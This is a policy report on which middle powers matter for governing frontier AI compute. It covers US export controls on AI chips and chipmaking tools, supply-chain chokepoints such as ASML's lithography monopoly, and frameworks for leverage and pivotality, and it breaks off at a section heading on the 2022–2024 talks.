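# Which middle powers are pivotal for governing frontier AI compute and supply chains

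## The AI chip supply chain and how export controls work

Frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, depend on compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run them. Compute is measured in chips or in operations, and training one frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. The United States and China lead in building these models, but neither makes everything the processors require. Dutch, Japanese and German firms supply machines and materials, Taiwanese firms do most of the fabrication, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory. Some finished chips go to data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and some pass through Singapore and Malaysia on their way to buyers elsewhere.

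All of these are middle powers, meaning states that cannot match the United States or China in AI but can still influence how it is developed, supplied or governed. Much of their influence comes from chokepoints, which are stages of the supply chain that are hard to enter, replace or bypass. Chips interest governments because they are physical goods. Only a few factories can make advanced processors, and a government can stop them at a border, whereas anyone can copy a published training method at almost no cost. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. How a middle power can help or hinder that effort depends on its place in the supply chain and on whose law covers the goods.

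### From design software to rented hours

Nvidia's H200, on sale since 2024, is a useful chip to trace through the supply chain because recent US rules focus on chips of its class, though it is old by the standards of late 2026. Nvidia's engineers in California design it with software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens EDA, a US-based arm of the German group. Neither Nvidia nor its main American rival, AMD, owns a chip factory.

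Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines were followed by extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer features. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and sells most of the DUV immersion machines too. Its EUV machines contain mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German firms. Other tools lay down thin films, etch them away and inspect the result. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA share most of that market with Tokyo Electron of Japan.

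Japan also leads in materials. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are the two largest makers of silicon wafers, and a handful of Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which the pattern forms. China's strength is earlier in the supply chain, in raw inputs. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, puts China's share of rare-earth refining at about 90 percent.

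Fabrication is the most concentrated of the large steps. TSMC of Taiwan makes the H200 and AMD's processors. In the second quarter of 2026 it held a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market (the business of making chips to other firms' designs), according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4 percent, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover all chips, including cheap ones for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's share of AI processor production. Späth gives 92 percent for the most advanced chips, but that number comes from a 2021 study and is better read as "nearly all" than as a current measurement.

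An AI processor's usefulness depends on how fast it can fetch data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds this up by placing stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. South Korean firms dominate the HBM market. SK hynix took 50 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The shares total 101, presumably because of rounding.) TSMC usually also does the packaging, which mounts the processor and memory together on one base. Without this step, the two cannot exchange data fast enough for AI work, so a shortage of packaging lines can delay chips that are otherwise finished.

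Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build the processors into servers, commonly eight to a machine, in plants in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere. Most of the servers go to large American cloud companies. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services account for close to two-thirds of US cloud revenue, and most other countries depend almost entirely on US providers for cloud computing.

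A company can use a chip without possessing it by renting hours on an H200 in another country over a network, an arrangement known as remote access. In January 2009, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS did not narrow that position until November 2026.

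### Lists, names, uses and services

An export control is a rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter has to know what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, because any of these can mean a licence is required.

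Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sort US export control powers into four kinds, including list-based and end-user controls. List-based controls apply to goods on the Commerce Control List, which describes them by their technical features. AI chips fall under entry 3A090, which BIS created in October 2022. End-user controls apply to named recipients. The Entity List names companies, institutions and people, including Huawei, to which nobody may ship covered goods without a licence, even goods that are otherwise unrestricted.

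End-use controls depend on how the buyer intends to use an item. The October 2022 controls covered items for making "advanced-node" chips in China, which BIS defined at the time as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND storage with 128 layers or more. Services controls apply to people, so an American engineer may need a licence to help run an advanced Chinese chip plant even if none of its machines come from the United States.

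The effect of the licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. For chips bound for China, it has mostly applied a presumption of denial, so the requirement works as a ban. Its October 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for most other countries where a licence was needed, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo (BIS, 2023).

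### Total processing performance

BIS needs a number to decide which chips are too powerful to sell freely, and it uses total processing performance (TPP). The calculation is short:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The main licensing threshold is 4,800.

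The first version of the test had a second condition, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia made versions of its processors for Chinese customers with slower links, which stayed under that limit and kept their full processing power. BIS later conceded that such chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed condition and added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. This measure covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine to get the same result.

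BIS has since used TPP for other purposes. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip bound for China with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second gets case-by-case review instead of presumed denial. The H200 qualifies. One condition on the seller is that shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of the volume sold for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. For rented compute, BIS now adds up the TPP of a whole data centre. The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about 760 H200s.

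### How a foreign-made machine falls under US law

These controls would be of limited use if they stopped at the US border, since so much of the supply chain lies outside it. Two rules extend them abroad. Suppose, for example, that a South Korean company builds an etching tool near Seoul and sells it for $4 million to a chip plant in China, and the tool never enters the United States.

The de minimis rule sets how much US content brings a foreign-made product under US export controls. For goods going to China, the threshold is usually 25 percent of the product's value. A $4 million Korean tool with $600,000 worth of controlled American parts is 15 percent US content, so under the ordinary rule the company can ship it to China without a US license.

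The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is the product of US technology, regardless of their share of American parts. BIS first used it against particular companies, above all Huawei, and then for whole categories of goods. The rule prevents a Chinese designer from simply ordering an AI processor from TSMC, because the tools in TSMC's Taiwan factory include American ones.

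BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened both rules for chipmaking equipment in December 2024. It removed the 25 percent allowance for specified tools going to China, so a single US-origin chip anywhere inside was now enough to bring a tool under US controls. The Korean tool's controller board carries a chip from a factory that uses American machines, which is enough for the chip to count as American. Allen and Goldston point out that practically every chip on earth meets this definition. So the Korean company needs a US licence to send its own machine from Korea to China, and it should expect a refusal.

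A foreign toolmaker could ignore a US export rule, and no American customs officer would be there to stop the shipment. But it buys American parts and software, probably has American customers, and could be added to the Entity List. This threat works only on companies that need something from the United States, which now include nearly all advanced toolmakers.

BIS waived the zero threshold for tools shipped from a list of countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted controls of their own. South Korea was not on the list when the rule came out, though Allen and Goldston expected that it could be added if it adopted equivalent controls. Späth calls the zero threshold a clear violation of trade sovereignty and writes that it gives Washington authority over any foreign company's product. The second claim is too broad, because the threshold covers only particular tools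 for particular destinations, and an ally can largely avoid it by adopting similar controls.

### Why Wassenaar is too slow, and what allied laws lack

Governments used to settle such controls by agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded the Cold War committee that kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc, maintains common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and its members write those lists into national law. Every member, including Russia, must consent to adding an item, and members can normally add items only once a year. Allen and Goldston estimate that an addition can take up to three years even when conditions are good. By contrast, BIS rewrote its chip thresholds twelve months after first publishing them. Wassenaar's founding document also bars measures directed "against any state or group of states", which rules out a control aimed at China.

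Some members have tried to work around Russia by informally adopting the same controls, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". Each ally still acts under its own statutes, which give it less legal authority than BIS has. The table is based on Allen and Goldston's March 2025 survey.

| Power | United States | Netherlands, Germany | Japan | South Korea, Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control items beyond the multilateral lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
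| Name companies that need a licence | Yes, including chip and AI firms | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Yes, but narrower than the US list |
| Control unlisted goods by use | Includes advanced chip production | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Same limits | Same limits |
| Control services by citizens | Includes advanced chip production | Weapons of mass destruction | Same limit | Same limit |
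| Reach goods made abroad | Yes | No real equivalent | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

American and allied controls on services differ mainly because the governments interpret their rules on weapons of mass destruction differently. Allied export control systems rest on multilateral agreements that deal mainly with the spread of such weapons, and American controls on services traditionally dealt with them too. In October 2022, however, the US Bureau of Industry and Security declared that helping China make advanced chips could amount to support for such weapons. No ally reads its own law that way, but some have other legal tools. South Korea has used an industrial-secrets act to stop companies moving technology to China, and Taiwan restricts what its citizens and firms may do for the Chinese chip industry.

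Japan's export restrictions on South Korea were less effective because Japan had no power to control goods made abroad. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for shipments of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms legally avoided the requirement by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which defeated much of its purpose. An equivalent of the foreign direct product rule would have covered what those subsidiaries made.

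Weak law does not explain every delay in allied export controls. When the Netherlands and Japan decided to control chipmaking tools in 2023, they could do so under existing law. The Dutch used a public-security clause in the EU's dual-use regulation, and the Japanese used a 1949 foreign trade act. Both countries announced their plans in March, but the Japanese controls took effect only in July and the Dutch in September. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most of it came from those two countries. Allen and Goldston leave open whether poor American diplomacy or allied reluctance caused the delay. The MATCH Act, a US bill of 2026, would press allies to adopt US controls on chipmaking equipment for China, or apply them unilaterally.

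### Main US steps, October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022:** BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools going to China, and restricts Americans' help to advanced chip plants there.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS redraws the chip thresholds and extends the licence requirement to more countries.
- **2 December 2024:** BIS adds 140 companies to the Entity List, controls HBM and expands the foreign direct product rule.
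- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **10 November 2025:** BIS suspends for one year a September rule on affiliates of listed companies, in BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).
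- **15 January 2026:** BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China.
- **31 May 2026:** BIS confirms that foreign units of Chinese companies need licences for advanced AI chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
- **19 November 2026:** BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect, restricting large-scale remote access by Chinese companies and formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule.

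## How to tell whether a state is pivotal

A state is pivotal if changing its choice, with other states' choices held fixed, would change whether a policy or agreement works. Applying this test requires naming a specific policy and stating what other states are doing. Nine middle powers make, house or pass on something that frontier AI needs, but a place in the supply chain does not by itself make a state pivotal.

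The United States is trying to keep DUV immersion machines out of China. ASML's only competitor in these machines is Nikon of Japan. Suppose Japan has stopped Nikon's sales. If Washington relies on the Dutch government to stop ASML's, the Netherlands is pivotal, because China keeps buying if the Dutch refuse. If Washington instead applies the foreign direct product rule and ASML obeys it, the machines stay out of China whatever the Dutch government decides. The Netherlands is then no longer pivotal for this policy, even though ASML's machines are as hard to replace as before.

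The test gives odd answers when several states refuse at once. An EUV machine needs Zeiss's mirrors from Germany and an export licence from the Netherlands. If both governments blocked sales to some buyer, neither could restore them by lifting its block alone, so the test would find neither pivotal. Yet either could have stopped the sales by itself. It helps to ask how often a state's choice would be decisive across many combinations of other states' choices, what the state would lose by acting, and how soon others would feel the effect.

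### Middle powers and pivotal states

Chatham House also defines AI middle powers by comparison with the United States and China, but the term "middle power" is much older. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on its meaning (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). They usually judge whether a state qualifies by its military and economic weight, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies and description of itself.

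Schwab and colleagues instead define middle powers by their role in AI. These countries have a market, regional influence or rules that affect how others use AI, but no domestic developer of frontier models. The definition of a frontier model comes from a 2025 California law, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. France and Canada are borderline cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models below that threshold.

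Taiwan, Singapore and Japan don't fit the older meaning of "middle power" well. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state and it has no seat at the United Nations, which rules out much of the diplomacy that middle powers are known for. Singapore is too small, with about six million people, and it set up the Forum of Small States at the UN. Japan is too big because it belongs to the G7 and in 2012 was among the world's top ten for both military spending and economic output. All three fit the AI meaning, which doesn't depend on size or diplomatic status.

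In the early 1900s the British geographer Halford Mackinder used "pivot" to mean a region of Eurasia more than any one country. Chase, Hill and Kennedy (1996) introduced the modern phrase in *Pivotal States and U.S. Strategy*, which urged Washington to concentrate on a few large developing countries whose success or collapse would spread across their regions. Their later book covered Indonesia, India, Pakistan, Turkey, Egypt, South Africa, Brazil, Algeria and Mexico. According to Kirkus Reviews (1998), its contributors assessed each country by its regional position and its relations with the United States. None of the nine is home to a maker of lithography machines, advanced AI processors or high-bandwidth memory.

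*Why Are Pivot States So Pivotal?* (Sweijs, Oosterveld and colleagues, 2014), a study for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, scores countries by counting their strategic goods, such as a major port, a border with a great power or large income from natural resources. It keeps the 33 countries with at least three, then picks about two dozen of them that lay between the spheres of influence of rival great powers. A country's score is the same for every issue, whereas the test used above has to be repeated for each policy. The Netherlands, for example, can pass that test for lithography machines and fail it for processors smuggled through Southeast Asia.

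### Swing states and chokepoint holders

In international relations, a swing state is a country that deals with rival great powers without committing itself to one. Cliff Kupchan of the consultancy Eurasia Group lists Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye as swing states.

In *Pivotal States, Not Swing States*, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that "swing" implies a choice between two camps that these countries want to avoid. He prefers "pivotal", but excludes Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan because they depend on American security guarantees and so have little room to manoeuvre. He later lists Taiwan among the states that could become pivotal. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, classes South Korea and Singapore as "technological swing states", which have technical capacity and enough flexibility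 to deal with both camps.

The disagreement is mostly about how free these governments are to choose. That matters for predicting what they will do, but it doesn't settle whether their choices have consequences. The Netherlands, a NATO member with no intention of changing sides, can greatly affect whether China can buy an EUV machine, while Brazil, which appears on most lists of swing states, has no effect on it.

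A chokepoint holder is a state with legal authority over a chokepoint. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the stages of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust agencies use to judge how concentrated a market is. The index sums the squares of each seller's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Based on July 2026 figures, EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, while cloud computing scores 1,410.

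These scores treat each firm as a separate seller, but governments issue export licences. The HBM revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 give an index of about 3,900. If SK hynix and Samsung count as one seller, because the South Korean government licenses both firms' exports, the index rises to about 7,200.

Concentration alone is a poor guide to how a supplier state could hurt its customers. Akimitsu shows that an input's price affects the cost of the final product only in proportion to its share of that cost. If a chemical makes up 0.1 percent of the cost of a processor, tripling its price adds 0.2 percent to that cost. The greater danger is that the chemical becomes unavailable, because then nobody can make the processor. How much harm this would do depends on the factors that *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026)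 lists alongside market share: the cost of switching, the time needed to approve a new supplier's product, inventories, and the time needed to build new capacity.

### Weaponized interdependence

Most writing on chokepoints borrows from Farrell and Newman (2019), who coined the phrase "weaponized interdependence". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in the same system. Farrell and Newman found that finance and the internet had become concentrated around dominant hubs, whereas liberal theorists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected global networks to make countries depend on one another, with several competing hubs and gaps that would fill in over time. The largest hubs keep growing because newcomers find it cheaper and more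 useful to connect to whichever hub already has the most connections. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and governments later use them for leverage.

A state with authority over a hub can collect information from whatever passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Both require legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that allow the government to use it. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks and by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its European allies could use SWIFT for both purposes if they agreed. The United States could collect information from its own internet companies without anyone else's agreement, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries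 off.

The chip supply chain partly matches this picture. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the hub in frontier AI is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them, rather than a network like SWIFT. ASML has the central position, and the Dutch government has jurisdiction over it. Dutch institutions are weaker, since the Netherlands has no real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. Farrell and Newman expected only the United States, the European Union, China and perhaps a couple of others to benefit from weaponizing networks, though they acknowledged that other states could disrupt those networks.

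Middle powers could also use the panopticon effect, which gets less attention, by collecting information that companies in the supply chain already have. TSMC knows which processors it makes and for whom, ASML's engineers work beside its machines in customers' factories, and data-centre operators know who rents their hardware. Collecting this information doesn't interrupt business, so it is less risky for a government than stopping shipments, though the country's own privacy and commercial secrecy laws may restrict it.

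Keohane and Nye were partly right about chips, because American firms and Asian factories depend on each other. Chatham House concludes that full self-sufficiency in AI is impossible even for the two superpowers. A government that cuts off supplies therefore has to expect the other side to do the same.

### Three conditions for leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another state's decision by the prospect of withholding something it needs. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, sets out what a middle power would need in order to have it. The author previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute and drew the conditions from interviews with former American and Dutch officials about the talks on ASML's DUV machines. They are:

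1. The middle power controls a chokepoint asset that the leading powers cannot easily substitute.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation by the leading power for as long as the dispute requires.

Suppliers differ in how hard they are to replace and how long replacing them takes. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, rates a country's exposure by how concentrated the supply is, how costly it is to switch and how long a replacement would take. It finds, for instance, that Singapore is very exposed in chips and frontier model training but only moderately exposed in the use of models, because software now lets a company swap one model for another fairly easily.

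The second condition is a good rule of thumb, but it isn't strictly necessary, because it leaves out how much each side wants to win. Suppose that a halt in EUV shipments would harm the Netherlands by 10 units and the United States by 8, and that the concession is worth 20 to the Dutch and would set the Americans back 5. An American government that believed the threat would rather concede. The Dutch might also be willing to carry it out, since they would lose 10 but gain 20 if the halt succeeded. Conversely, a threat to cause enormous damage has no effect on a government that is sure it will never be carried out.

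Escalation can be vertical, within the same supply chain, or horizontal, in another area. If the Netherlands stopped EUV shipments to American customers, Washington could escalate vertically by cutting ASML off from the American parts and software in its machines, or horizontally by using finance or the security guarantee the Dutch rely on. Dylan traces this American advantage to structural power, the power to set the terms on which others produce and trade. Of the three conditions, this one seems the hardest for a middle power to meet, since every state covered here either buys its advanced technology from the United States or depends on it for defence, and most do both.

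Leverage also weakens with each use. A customer that has been cut off once will pay a good deal for a second supplier, which undermines the first condition. Sim and colleagues therefore advise governments that hold a chokepoint to keep it as a deterrent within a coalition of allies rather than use it routinely.

A state can be pivotal without having leverage. If smugglers route processors through one port, an export control may work only if the host government inspects cargo. That government could not easily demand much from Washington in return for cooperating, because Washington could restrict the country's own chip purchases. A state can also have leverage over an agreement in which it has no role, as Saudi Arabia would if it used oil to influence an agreement on lithography machines.

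### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to measure how often a supplier would be decisive. If the suppliers of an AI processor agree to take part one at a time, in a random order, the credit goes to the supplier whose joining first enables the group to make the processor. A supplier's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which it gets the credit.

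Three suppliers, A, B and C, can join a group in six orders. The table shows which supplier completes the group in each order, first when all three are essential and then when A is essential but B and C can replace each other.

| Order of joining | All three essential | A essential, B or C enough |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | B |
| A, C, B | B | C |
| B, A, C | C | A |
| B, C, A | A | A |
| C, A, B | B | A |
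| C, B, A | A | A |

When all three are essential, the last to join always completes the group. Each supplier is last in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/3. When B and C can replace each other, A completes the group in four orders and has a value of 2/3, while B and C have 1/6 each. The values are the same for a group that wants to stop production, because A can stop it alone but B and C can do so only together.

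The second case shows why rival suppliers have a reason to coordinate. B and C have a combined value of 1/3 when they act separately. If they merge, or one government decides for both, they become one of two essential players, each with a value of 1/2. Setting aside Micron's smaller output, this is roughly the difference between counting SK hynix and Samsung as competitors and counting South Korea as a single supplier.

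The result depends on how one divides up the chain. Treating American design software as a fourth essential input lowers everyone's value to 1/4, and listing Zeiss separately from ASML lowers it again. The model also treats a supplier as either replaceable or not, so it cannot represent partial substitutes. Nikon can make DUV immersion machines, but it is only a partial substitute if it cannot make enough to replace ASML's.

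The model's more serious omissions are retaliation and alliances. In the model, a state can refuse to take part without consequences. A real government that refuses may lose export markets, access to American chips or military protection, so two states with the same Shapley value can face very different losses. The model also treats every order of joining as equally likely, but Japan and the Netherlands are much more likely to join a group led by the United States than one led by China. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, is very unlikely to join a group led by Beijing. And if Washington can order ASML not to ship, the Netherlands is only partly an independent player. Shapley values are therefore useful for seeing how substitutes weaken a supplier, but they are poor predictors of who will win a dispute.

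### How soon a halt is felt

Stopping the supply of chips does not affect the chips already in use. If a country has 100 units of compute installed and adds 100 a year, it will have 200 after one year. If deliveries stop for six months during that year, it will have 150, which is 25% less than it would have had but still 50% more than it started with.

A halt in deliveries of lithography machines takes longer to have an effect, because chip factories can keep using the machines they have. A halt in data-centre access cuts the user off from chips that are already running. The following numbers are invented to show the pattern, and each halt lasts for the first six months. Suppose that the machines delivered this year would raise chip output from 100 units this year to 140 next year, and that the halt in deliveries holds next year's output to 120. Suppose also that 40 of the original 100 units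 are in another country's data centres.

| What stops | Compute at the end of the halt | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 200 | 340 |
| Chip deliveries | 100 | 150 | 290 |
| Machine deliveries | 150 | 200 | 320 |
| Access to 40 rented units | 110 | 200 | 340 |

The loss of access takes effect at once and ends when access returns, although it could interrupt a training run. The chip halt does the most damage over two years. The machine halt has no effect in the first year and reduces the total by about 6 percent by the end of the second, and the reduction would be larger if the halt lasted longer. A halt in memory deliveries would have much the same effect as a halt in chips.

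Inventories and work in progress delay the effect of a chip or memory halt, because an advanced chip spends several months in production and some finished stock is usually on hand. If the supplier stops exports but keeps its factories running, and ships the backlog when the halt ends, the user may still have 200 units at the end of the year. Other shortages can hide the effect too. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection. A company storing processors until a data centre has electricity will hardly notice a short halt in deliveries.

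Withdrawing maintenance for lithography machines would take effect faster than halting deliveries of new ones. ASML's machines need spare parts and specialised engineers, who learn some repairs only through experience. Without this support, output from existing machines would fall, possibly within weeks or months. A six-month halt in deliveries would only slow growth, by holding back about 35 of the roughly 70 EUV machines ASML makes a year.

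Timing affects the third condition for leverage. When a government stops machine exports, its own company loses revenue immediately and retaliation may follow within days, but the customer may not run short of chips for a year or more. The supplier state would have to withstand the pressure for that long before its threat did much harm. Stopping machine exports is therefore a poor tool in a short crisis, but a better one for a long-term policy that the United States supports, such as keeping China from making advanced chips.

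### Three ways to matter

The most obvious way for a middle power to matter is to cut off supply or access. The Netherlands and Taiwan can refuse to ship their goods, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia can refuse access to data centres on their territory. How much this matters depends on how hard the goods or data centres are to replace. If the aim is to change a great power's decision, the three conditions also apply.

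A hub matters to enforcement for almost the opposite reason. It is one of many places through which controlled goods can leak, and a single gap may be enough to undermine the controls. If Singapore and Malaysia both let processors through to unauthorised buyers, a crackdown in one may only move the traffic to the other. In that case neither is pivotal alone, but each becomes pivotal once the other has closed its gap. Closing a gap takes administrative capacity, such as customs officers who check re-exports and regulators who know who rents the servers. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that if the great powers restrict their best AI to a circle of trusted partners, a middle power will have to be both indispensable and able to police leaks, which includes enforcing export controls and guarding model weights, the files that contain a trained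 model.

Some states might also help rivals trust an agreement. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, neither would take the other's word for it, and a third state could help with inspections or certification. Tran sees this kind of brokerage as a source of influence for swing states. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, so a close alliance with either would be a drawback, and a state that had recently cut off China's chip supply would struggle to persuade Beijing that it was neutral.

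Few middle powers have the institutions for such a role so far. Schwab and colleagues mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions as of July 2026 and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

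## The Netherlands: lithography machines

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is the most complete in the chip supply chain, and the company must follow Dutch export law. From 2022 to 2024 American officials pressed the Dutch government to stop sales of the older DUV immersion machines to China. In 2026 the US Congress took up the MATCH Act, which would go much further. These two disputes are the best available evidence of how much bargaining power the monopoly gives the Dutch.

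### How the machines print a circuit

A chip factory starts with a silicon wafer coated in photoresist. A lithography machine projects light onto the wafer using a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit, and the light hardens or softens the resist it reaches. The factory washes away the soft resist, etches the surface underneath with a corrosive chemical and strips off the remaining resist. It repeats this process for each layer, and an advanced chip needs dozens of layers.

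A short formula gives the finest lines that a machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The smallest half-pitch a lithography machine can print equals k times the wavelength of its light, divided by its numerical aperture. Numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the lens handles, and k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. DUV immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.28, they can print a half-pitch of 40 nanometres. Most EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, but their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the same k gives a half-pitch of about 11 nanometres.

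A factory can print finer lines with an immersion machine by splitting the pattern. It prints one set of lines 80 nanometres apart, then a second set in the gaps, leaving lines 40 nanometres apart. According to Dylan, immersion machines are used for process nodes from 40 down to 7 nanometres, and EUV takes over at 5. (Node names are trade labels, so a "7-nanometre" chip need not have any part that measures 7 nanometres.) Splitting patterns is slow and spoils more chips, but Chinese factories still do it, and Huawei's Ascend AI processors are made this way, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

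The second set of lines has to land exactly between the first. Engineers call the alignment error overlay. In the example above, the lines and gaps are each 20 nanometres wide, so an error of 2.4 nanometres makes one gap 12 percent too narrow and its neighbour 12 percent too wide. An error of 1.5 nanometres changes them by 7.5 percent. With four exposures, the gaps shrink to 10 nanometres and the same errors come to 24 and 15 percent. Governments wrote overlay into their export rules because it is a rough guide to how advanced a chip an immersion machine can make.

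### Why ASML has no rival in EUV

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. It hits each one twice and heats it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds it with a laser from Trumpf. Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors.

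Money and politics also kept rivals out. Philips and ASM International founded ASML in 1984, and in the early years Dutch government subsidies paid for about half of its research. According to Dylan, estimates of EUV's development cost run to tens of billions of dollars. Much of the early work was American. When Congress cut the Energy Department's funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML had its own project with Zeiss, and the two efforts merged in 1999. Trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and acquired its EUV licence. This made ASML the only lithography firm with access to the American patents.

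The monopoly therefore came with ties to the United States. ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Energy Department. The company's largest research site outside Europe is the former Silicon Valley Group campus in Connecticut, and a subsidiary in San Jose makes the electron-beam tools that find defects at EUV scale.

None of the alternatives is close to replacing EUV. Canon has spent years on nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too quickly. China's lithography industry meets only about 1 percent of the country's needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

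China has never received an EUV machine. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked the first sale at the last minute, under heavy American pressure, and Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV. Later disputes have been about DUV immersion machines. Washington wants the Dutch to refuse to sell DUV machines to China, so they can't use that refusal as a threat against Washington. To put pressure on the United States, they would have to withhold EUV machines, which American customers and their suppliers need.

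### New machines and installed machines

According to IO+, Chinese firms bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. A ban on new sales would not remove them.

Servicing, which covers spare parts, calibration, software updates and repairs, is a separate business from selling tools and has its own rules. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service tools in China's advanced factories. Dutch and Japanese firms may, including tools they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American officials have reason to dislike this gap because allied engineers keep Chinese factories running, and American toolmakers have reason to dislike it because their competitors are paid for work they have to turn down.

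### The talks of 2022 to 2024

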